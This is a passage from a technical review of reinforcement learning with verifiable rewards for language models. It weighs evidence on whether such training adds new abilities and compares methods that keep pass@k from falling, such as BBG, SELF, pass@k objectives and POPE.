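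The paper's own experiments examine how this process can produce new abilities. The researchers invented algebraic systems that no model could have seen before, trained models with GRPO on single operations, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.3, a chain of five succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. Raising the probability for each step to 0.7 raises the probability for the chain to about 0.17. Training on single operations can therefore make chains solvable without ever rewarding the model for solving a chain.

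Of the tasks that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% rose to a success rate of at least 12.5%, and these averaged about 60%. The Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had mastered, but the Qwen models mostly did not.

Whether these are new abilities depends partly on the definition. A model with a 0.0024 success rate on a task has about a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, but only about an 8% chance of failing all of 1,024. Some of the tasks that looked impossible would therefore probably have been solved with more attempts. The improvement is still large for most practical purposes, since few users would draw a thousand samples to find one correct answer.

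### Whether a falling pass@k means that nothing new was learned

A model can lose more problems than it gains during RLVR and still learn something new, and DeepScaleR's 12 newly solved problems may be an example. Researchers disagree about how much RLVR adds beyond what the base model could solve with enough attempts.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning adds little. The paper compares trained models with their base models on mathematics, science, factual questions, programming and logic puzzles. The models below had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. A question counts as gained if only the trained model solved it and as lost if only the base model did.

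| Trained model | Questions | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 3,404 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 3,404 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-7B | 3,404 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3,404 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,950 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,950 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, although each still solved at least 93% of the questions its base model had solved. AceReason-7B had a net loss here despite its lead in Yang's test, which covered only mathematics and stopped at 128 attempts. On the mathematics questions alone, it gained 5 and lost 9, which is too few to establish a difference.

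RLVR can reinforce only solutions that the current model samples, which is another reason to expect limits. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) also derives a bound on how far, in KL divergence, a single on-policy update moves the model. But the bound is relative to the current model, so, as with clipping, small changes can accumulate over many updates. Wu and colleagues also point out that a language model gives every possible text some positive probability. The "leash" therefore makes some solutions unlikely to appear in a realistic number of attempts, but the model could still produce them.

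Lucky guesses also matter more with so many attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, and version 1 of ProRL solved 25. Random guessing would find the answer to a given AIME problem within that many attempts more than 99.9% of the time, so luck may account for some of the lost mathematics problems.

The best-known argument that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve, especially where the base model starts out weak, comes from ProRL. Its developers ran GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for an unusually long time and on many kinds of task, with a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically replaced. Wu and colleagues found some support for the claim in Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles. On three of its tasks, including one form of graph colouring, ProRL stayed ahead of the base model up to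 the largest number of attempts tested.

On other puzzles, the gain from training disappeared or reversed with more attempts. On another graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. Yang's later test, described above, also showed a loss for ProRL on competition problems.

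ProRL's extra gains outside mathematics mostly reflect more room for improvement, so the overall counts are weak evidence that it learns more on unfamiliar tasks. Of the 48 questions that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics, but the base model had left far more questions unsolved there. ProRL gained 5.5% of the unsolved questions outside mathematics and 6.6% of those within it. It also lost 9.8% of the already solved questions outside mathematics, compared with 4.4% within it.

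Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) demonstrate new learning more cleanly in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots, into a programming language that did not exist when the models were trained. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles from one family. If its success rate had averaged more than about 0.02%, at least one of those 12,800 attempts would probably have succeeded.

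Ordinary GRPO made no progress because no attempt ever earned a reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. They then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. Success stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose abruptly until the model solved nearly all the puzzles.

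This result is hard to explain if training only made the base model's existing solutions more likely. The training also differed from ordinary RLVR with right-or-wrong rewards, because it relied on partial credit to get the model started. The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the rate of full solutions stayed at zero. Training on some related families could replace partial credit. Practice at matching colour patterns enabled the model to solve the target puzzles, but equally difficult practice at treating colours as numbers did not.

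The models applied what they learned to some new tasks. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. Its success rates rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70% on several untrained combinations of features it had practised separately. On cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as motions that repeat exactly, its success rate stayed near zero. These tests covered chosen families of tasks, so they do not show whether the model lost the ability to solve other problems.

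Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that studies reach different conclusions because their training setups differ. They think RLVR mostly sharpens a model when responses are short (under about 8,000 tokens), the training problems are narrow and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. It can discover new solutions when it teaches the model to chain skills it already has, for example by generating an answer, checking it and trying again. In their earlier work, rewarding progress within a solution let a model solve many problems that had remained unsolved after 256 attempts, while rewarding only the final answer rarely did.

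This fits the Manufactoria result and may explain why so many short runs on standard mathematics problems find little new. It explains the losses less well. ProRL trained for a long time on varied tasks and learned to solve some problems that its base model could not, but it lost more than three times as many as it gained.

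## Training changes that protect pass@k and what they cost

A useful remedy must prevent the loss in pass@k while keeping the gains from training. Researchers have tried changing which problems the model trains on, how much each update counts, and how the model generates its attempts. These experiments also help identify the cause of the loss. If pass@k recovers when the model stops training on easy problems, those problems probably contributed to the loss. If it recovers with those problems still in the training set, the loss also depends on the training objective.

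### Spending fewer updates on solved problems

Chen and colleagues propose Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each problem by the marginal value described earlier, averaged over the success rates that could have produced the observed rollouts.

This average has a simple formula. If every success rate p is equally likely at the start, then after n failed rollouts p has the probability density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and the weight is

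∫₀¹ k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = k(n + 1) / (n + k)

After one success and n − 1 failures, the density is n(n + 1)p(1 − p)^(n − 1), and the weight is

kn(n + 1) / [(n + k)(n + k − 1)]

For n = 8 and k = 256, these give the earlier values of 8.73 and 0.27, so a single success cuts the weight by a factor of about 33.

The experiments used a gentler version of BBG with k = 16. It weights problems by 6.00, 2.09, 0.66 and 0.19 when zero, one, two and three of the eight rollouts are correct, and skips problems with four or more correct. When all eight rollouts fail, BBG lowers their probability. It also multiplies updates from correct rollouts by 0.3, as in weighted REINFORCE, a method from Zhu and colleagues. Comparing BBG with weighted REINFORCE alone therefore shows what the problem weights add.

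Chen and colleagues compared the methods in the same setup as their 20-epoch run. On OlympiadBench, BBG had a pass@256 of 78.5%, the same as the base model, compared with 74.6% for weighted REINFORCE and 68.7% for ordinary REINFORCE. But BBG improved accuracy on single attempts less than GRPO did. It raised pass@1 from the base model's 28.5% to 37.1%, a little over three quarters of the improvement from GRPO, which reached 39.6%.

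Each method was run once. The paper gives two different pass@256 scores for weighted REINFORCE on OlympiadBench, 74.6% and 73.7%, so a difference of one point means little. BBG's lead of about four points is more substantial because it amounts to roughly 26 of the 675 problems. Its ten-point gain over the base model on AIME 2025 comes from three problems.

Two simpler changes, stopping training early and skipping problems with many correct rollouts (masking), also helped. Chen and colleagues applied both changes to weighted REINFORCE.

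| Training (scores in %) | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| Weighted REINFORCE, 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Skipping 8 of 8 correct | 36.5 | 77.6 | 32.6 | 80.2 |
| Skipping 7 or more correct | 37.6 | 76.4 | 34.8 | 80.6 |
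| Skipping 6 or more correct | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |

Skipping only the fully solved groups recovered about four fifths of the loss in pass@256 on both benchmarks. Also skipping problems with six or seven correct rollouts added little. This supports the view that easy problems do harm, but it is weaker evidence about GRPO, which already gets no signal from fully solved groups and still loses pass@256. Fully solved groups also contain only correct attempts, so skipping them removes much of the positive reinforcement along with the easy problems.

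Part of masking's benefit may come from less training. Stopping after five epochs, with every problem still in the training set, recovered almost as much pass@k on OlympiadBench as masking did. Masking can also lower pass@1. Chen and colleagues write that skipping problems with six or more correct rollouts keeps nearly all of the pass@1 from full training. This is true on OlympiadBench, but on Minerva pass@1 was 3.9 points lower than with full training.

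Nguyen and colleagues, the group that tracked saved solutions, developed a method called SELF that uses one attempt to decide whether to train on a problem. The model gives its greedy answer, choosing the most probable token at every step, and SELF trains only on problems where that answer is wrong. SELF tests the current model, so a problem drops out once the model learns it and returns if the model forgets it. The test takes little compute but is rough, because a model can give a wrong greedy answer to a problem it solves in 40% of its sampled attempts.

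SELF also replaces the usual KL penalty with the reversed form mentioned earlier, called forward KL:

KL(base ‖ trained) = sum over y of base(y) × log[base(y) / trained(y)]

The forward KL term in effect keeps training the model on responses from the base model. Suppose the probability of one solution falls from 0.01 to 0.00001 and the other solutions grow in proportion. The forward term is then about 0.06, while the usual KL divergence is about 0.01. If the probability falls by another factor of 1,000, the forward term rises to about 0.13 and the usual one hardly changes. Unlike the usual penalty, the forward term also keeps pushing up a solution's logit when its probability is close to zero. In the softmax model, this push approaches 0.01 times the penalty's strength.

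Nguyen and colleagues tested SELF with three models on four benchmarks, with k = 1,024 on the two AIME sets and k = 256 on MATH-500 and Minerva. SELF's pass@k was higher than GRPO's in all 12 comparisons and higher than the base model's in 9. Its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's in 7 of the 12, but never by more than about two points.

These results are only indirect evidence for dropping easy problems, because SELF also adds a forward KL term. For the 7B model, SELF's gain over GRPO was larger on Minerva than on MATH-500, with a pass@256 on Minerva of 71.7% compared with GRPO's 60.7%. Minerva is also the benchmark on which the Qwen models had stopped writing useful Python code. The forward KL term trains the model on the base model's responses, which would help preserve that coding style, so it might have produced much of the gain on Minerva even with the easy problems included.

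### Changing how much each update counts

Negative reinforcement keeps every problem but penalises wrong attempts more heavily than it rewards correct ones. Zhu and colleagues found that learning only from wrong attempts preserved pass@256 on MATH. When Chen and colleagues compared methods, the weighted version recovered 5.9 of the 9.8 points of pass@256 that ordinary REINFORCE lost on OlympiadBench, and 5.5 of the 8.5 points it lost on Minerva.

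This shows that pass@k can improve a lot without removing any problems. But the method also shifts weight towards hard problems. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, the absolute values of the rewards for eight rollouts add up to 8. Multiplying the rewards for correct rollouts by 0.3 reduces this total to 2.4 for a fully solved problem and leaves it at 8 for an unsolved one. The improvement is also consistent with easy problems causing the drop in pass@k.

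A more direct approach is to train on pass@k itself. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, generate n attempts at a problem and consider every possible set of k of them. A correct attempt changes the result of a set only if the other k − 1 attempts all fail. In the version they used for their experiments, a wrong attempt gets a reward of zero, and a correct one gets

(k/n) × C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)

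where c is the number of correct attempts. The fraction with the C terms is the share of sets containing this attempt in which it is the only success. For n = 16 and k = 8, it takes these values:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Share of sets in which a correct attempt is the only success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.001 |
| 10 or more | 0 |

The reward for success thus disappears as a problem becomes easy, and no separate rule is needed to remove it. When n is large, the share approaches (1 − p)^(k − 1), which is the marginal value divided by k.

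Walder and Karkhanis trained 8- and 9-billion-parameter models with 16 attempts per problem and repeated each run three times. For Llama-3.1-8B on the MATH test set, optimising pass@8 instead of pass@1 raised pass@16 from 56.8% to 61.9% and lowered pass@1 from 51.2% to 48.6%. On programming problems, the same model gained 6.5 points at k = 16 and lost 3.8 at k = 1. Optimising pass@8 for the first 1,500 steps and pass@1 afterwards kept pass@k higher without lowering pass@1. These comparisons are between trained models and stop at k = 16, so they do not show whether the method prevents pass@k from falling below the base model's at large k.

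The method made a much larger difference on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles. Training Gemma-2-9B on pass@1 stalled, and the model solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once. Training on pass@8 raised that share to 84% and pass@1 on new puzzles from 2.0% to 26.7%. A pass@k objective can therefore help a lot on hard tasks that the model sometimes solves.

Optimising pass@k does not help when the model almost never succeeds. In January 2026, Qu and colleagues reported that it did not make more problems solvable among those that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, and that larger values of k gave worse results than optimising pass@1. A pass@k objective only reweights the gradient of pass@1, and if no attempt succeeds, training has no estimate of that gradient to reweight.

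Qu and colleagues also argue that some pass@k objectives weaken the signal from the few successes by giving wrong attempts part of the reward. In the basic version of Walder and Karkhanis's method, with eight attempts, one success and k = 4, each wrong attempt gets 3/7 of the correct attempt's reward. This makes the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong attempts smaller relative to the size of the rewards.

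### A gentler preference for hard problems

A pass@k objective almost ignores problems the model solves half the time, which is why pass@1 suffers. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, use a milder weighting. Their target is the average of log p, the logarithm of the success rate, which can be written as a series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

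The powers of (1 − p) are the failure probabilities from the pass@k formula, so maximising log p raises pass@k for every k at once, with a weight of 1/k on each. With N rollouts, their method optimises the first N terms, so a small rise in the success rate has the weight

[1 − (1 − p)^N] / p

The table compares this with the weights under pass@1 and pass@16.

| Success rate | pass@1 | Maximum likelihood, 16 rollouts | pass@16 |
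|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 14.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 × 10^−14 |

The two objectives treat hard problems almost alike, but maximum likelihood never gives an easy problem less weight than pass@1 does.

The new method requires a small code change, dividing advantages by the mean of the group's rewards instead of their standard deviation. On a hard problem where one of eight rollouts is correct, the correct rollout has an advantage of +7 and each wrong one has −1. On an easy problem where seven are correct, each correct rollout has +0.14 and the wrong one has −1. The absolute advantages sum to 14 for the hard problem and 2 for the easy one, whereas GRPO gives both the same total.

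Tajwar and colleagues trained the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models for 1,000 steps, about five passes over 50,000 math problems. They tested each on four benchmarks, with k as high as 4,096 on the hardest two. In seven of the eight comparisons, the new method improved pass@k over both the base model and GRPO, with similar or better pass@1. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts to reach the same pass@k.

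They also trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs, which should make the harm from repeating easy problems severe. GRPO's pass@k fell sharply. The new method learned more slowly at first, but it overtook GRPO in pass@1 after about 30 epochs and kept pass@k above the base model's for much of the run. Easy problems had at least their usual weight throughout, so a model can keep training on them without the usual drop in pass@k if hard problems have enough weight in comparison.

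Another way to add that weight is to generate more rollouts for hard problems. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025; not the Yang of the crossover tests) does this with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The absolute values of a group's advantages then add up to 2Nu(1 − u), where N is the number of rollouts and u is the share that are correct. With eight rollouts, the total is 4 for a problem with four successes and 1.75 for a problem with one.

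The method estimates each problem's difficulty from a few rollouts, then adds more rollouts for the harder problems. In the schedule that worked best, a problem with success rate u has a target total absolute advantage of 2(1 − u) times that of a half-solved problem. For a problem with one success in eight rollouts, the target is 7. Each additional rollout adds about 0.22, so the problem needs 24 more, which brings it to the limit of 32 rollouts. A problem with seven successes in eight gets no extra rollouts but stays in training.

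This raised the pass@128 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks combined from 82.1% to 83.5%, while ordinary training lowered it to 81.4%. Pass@1 was also two points higher than with ordinary training. Giving every problem 32 rollouts produced nearly the same pass@1 but a pass@128 of only 80.3%, so the benefit seems to depend on which problems get the extra rollouts.

The researchers chose checkpoints in a way that exaggerates this advantage. They used the checkpoint with the best pass@1 for the baselines, but for their own method they used the one with the best pass@128 among those that exceeded the baseline's pass@1. Pass@128 also eventually declined in every setting, including their own, so extra rollouts may delay the loss without preventing it.

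### Rewarding different attempts

Other methods try to counteract concentration by rewarding variety. The simplest adds an entropy bonus, which makes token choices more random but does not necessarily make the model's ideas more varied. Qu and colleagues tried this on their hard problems, and separately tried a higher clipping limit so that rare successes could have more effect. Both raised entropy sharply, but the model solved hardly any more problems than with ordinary training.

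Song and colleagues instead reward variety in final answers. When the model gives an answer it has already given N times to the same question, it gets a bonus of 1/√N, up to a maximum of 1. This bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve its test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it encouraged the model to keep returning to answers already marked wrong.

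Subtracting a constant from the bonus gave better results. With a constant of 0.5, an answer the model has given fewer than four times gets a positive bonus, and one given more than four times gets a penalty. Groups in which every attempt is correct get neither. A second method penalises answers that repeat within the current group of attempts. Averaged over three runs, both methods beat GRPO both early and late in training at nearly every k up to 32, the largest value tested.

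A bonus on final answers can slow the model's concentration on the correct answer, but it cannot preserve several correct methods, because they all lead to that same answer. After a few epochs on an easy question, the correct answer has a penalty close to 0.5 while a new wrong answer has a bonus of 0.5, which offsets part of the reward for being right. Like negative reinforcement, this method therefore weakens the effect of easy problems while keeping them in training.

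Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure variety inside the model. They average the model's last-layer activations over all the tokens of an attempt, which gives one vector h per attempt. The bonus for attempt i is

hᵢᵀ (λI + sum over j of hⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹ hᵢ

where the sum covers all attempts in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The bonus is large when an attempt's vector points in a direction that few others share. If seven of eight attempts have the same vector of length 1 and the eighth is at right angles to it, each of the seven gets a bonus of about 1/7 and the eighth gets almost 1. Training adds a multiple of this bonus to the reward for correctness.

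With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary GRPO reduced pass@k below the starting model's at large k on MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2024. Adding the bonus preserved or improved pass@k at up to 256 attempts, with limited losses at small k. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus matched GRPO's pass@256 in 80 attempts. Its responses were also less probable under the starting model than that model's own responses, while GRPO's were more probable. This is direct evidence that the bonus did not simply sharpen the starting model's distribution. These results did not require removing easy problems from training.

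The bonus does not distinguish good unusual attempts from bad ones. Tuyls and colleagues also used it to select varied attempts from a large pool, without any training. This selection helped strong models most and sometimes made weak ones worse. It also failed when they generated the pool at a high temperature, perhaps because incoherent text also counts as novel.

### Starting from part of a known solution

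All of the methods above work poorly on problems that the model never solves. They can discourage wrong attempts or reward unusual ones, but they provide no information about what a correct solution looks like. POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), introduced by Qu and colleagues, provides some of that information by letting the model start from the opening of a human-written solution.

The method has four steps.

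1. Take a problem that the model cannot solve and a known solution to it.
2. Try openings of several lengths and keep the shortest one from which the model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Put this opening in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from there.
4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening.

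The model trains only on the text it writes itself, so it does not learn to reproduce the human text. The opening makes it possible for the model to earn a reward.

The table below adds POPE to the earlier results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on hard and easy problems. It also includes scores on HMMT, a high-school competition that is generally harder than AIME.

| Training (pass@1 / pass@16, %) | Hard set | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
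|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| Hard | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |

POPE improved every score, most of all on the hard problems. Its effect on AIME 2025 was negligible once the training set included the easy problems. The gain in pass@16 on HMMT was larger, at ten points, but that is only about three problems because these competitions have so few.

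On the hard set, adding the easy problems cut pass@1 from 13.6% to 2.2% without POPE, but only from 15.5% to 14.0% with it. The easy problems were the same in both cases, so most of the damage to pass@1 depended on the hard problems having too little signal of their own, as ray interference predicts. The protection was weaker at k = 16, where the easy problems lowered pass@k by six points with POPE and eight without it.

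Practice on problems that come with the opening steps of a solution surprisingly also helps the model when those steps are absent. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model often goes back over the given steps as it works, and so learns to succeed from points it could also reach alone. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the opening. As they expected, it then did better on problems with the opening and worse on problems without it.

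Fine-tuning on the full human solutions was much less effective. It gave a pass@16 of 12.4% on the hard set and lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 to 33.9%, well below the starting model's score. Known solutions helped only when the model continued them in its own way.

### Comparing the costs

Each row of the next table compares results within one study. Scores from different rows are not comparable because the studies used different training data, sampling settings and grading rules. Even for the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 on MATH-500 was 64.5% in one study and 59.7% in another. The table leaves out maximum likelihood and the exploration bonuses, whose results appear mostly in graphs.

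| Method and what it replaces | Model and test | pass@1: base / ordinary / new | pass@k: base / ordinary / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBG, for GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 64.5 / 77.5 / 75.6 | k = 256: 96.2 / 93.0 / 96.6 |
| Weighted REINFORCE, for REINFORCE | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 64.5 / 75.5 / 76.5 | k = 256: 96.2 / 92.0 / 94.4 |
| SELF, for GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 59.7 / 80.4 / 79.8 | k = 256: 96.0 / 92.8 / 97.8 |
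| Pass@8 objective, for pass@1 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH test set | not given / 51.2 / 48.6 | k = 16: not given / 56.8 / 61.9 |
| Extra rollouts, for a fixed 8 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five benchmarks | 30.1 / 55.3 / 57.3 | k = 128: 82.1 / 81.4 / 83.5 |
| POPE, for the same mixture without it | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HMMT 2025 | 29.1 / 37.0 / 40.5 | k = 16: 53.0 / 60.1 / 70.4 |

Some of the methods that reduce pass@1 little or not at all need more compute or data. Extra rollouts can quadruple the number of attempts at a hard problem, and POPE needs a written solution to every hard problem. BBG generates attempts for many problems that it then skips, because attempting a problem is its only way to identify it as easy.

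When these training changes lower pass@1, the model catches up within a few attempts. On MATH-500, BBG is about two points behind GRPO at k = 1, level with it at k = 2 and ahead from k = 4. The Llama model trained on pass@8 is slightly ahead at k = 2. The loss therefore matters mainly to people who use only a model's first answer, because anyone who can check several answers is better off with the model trained to protect pass@k.
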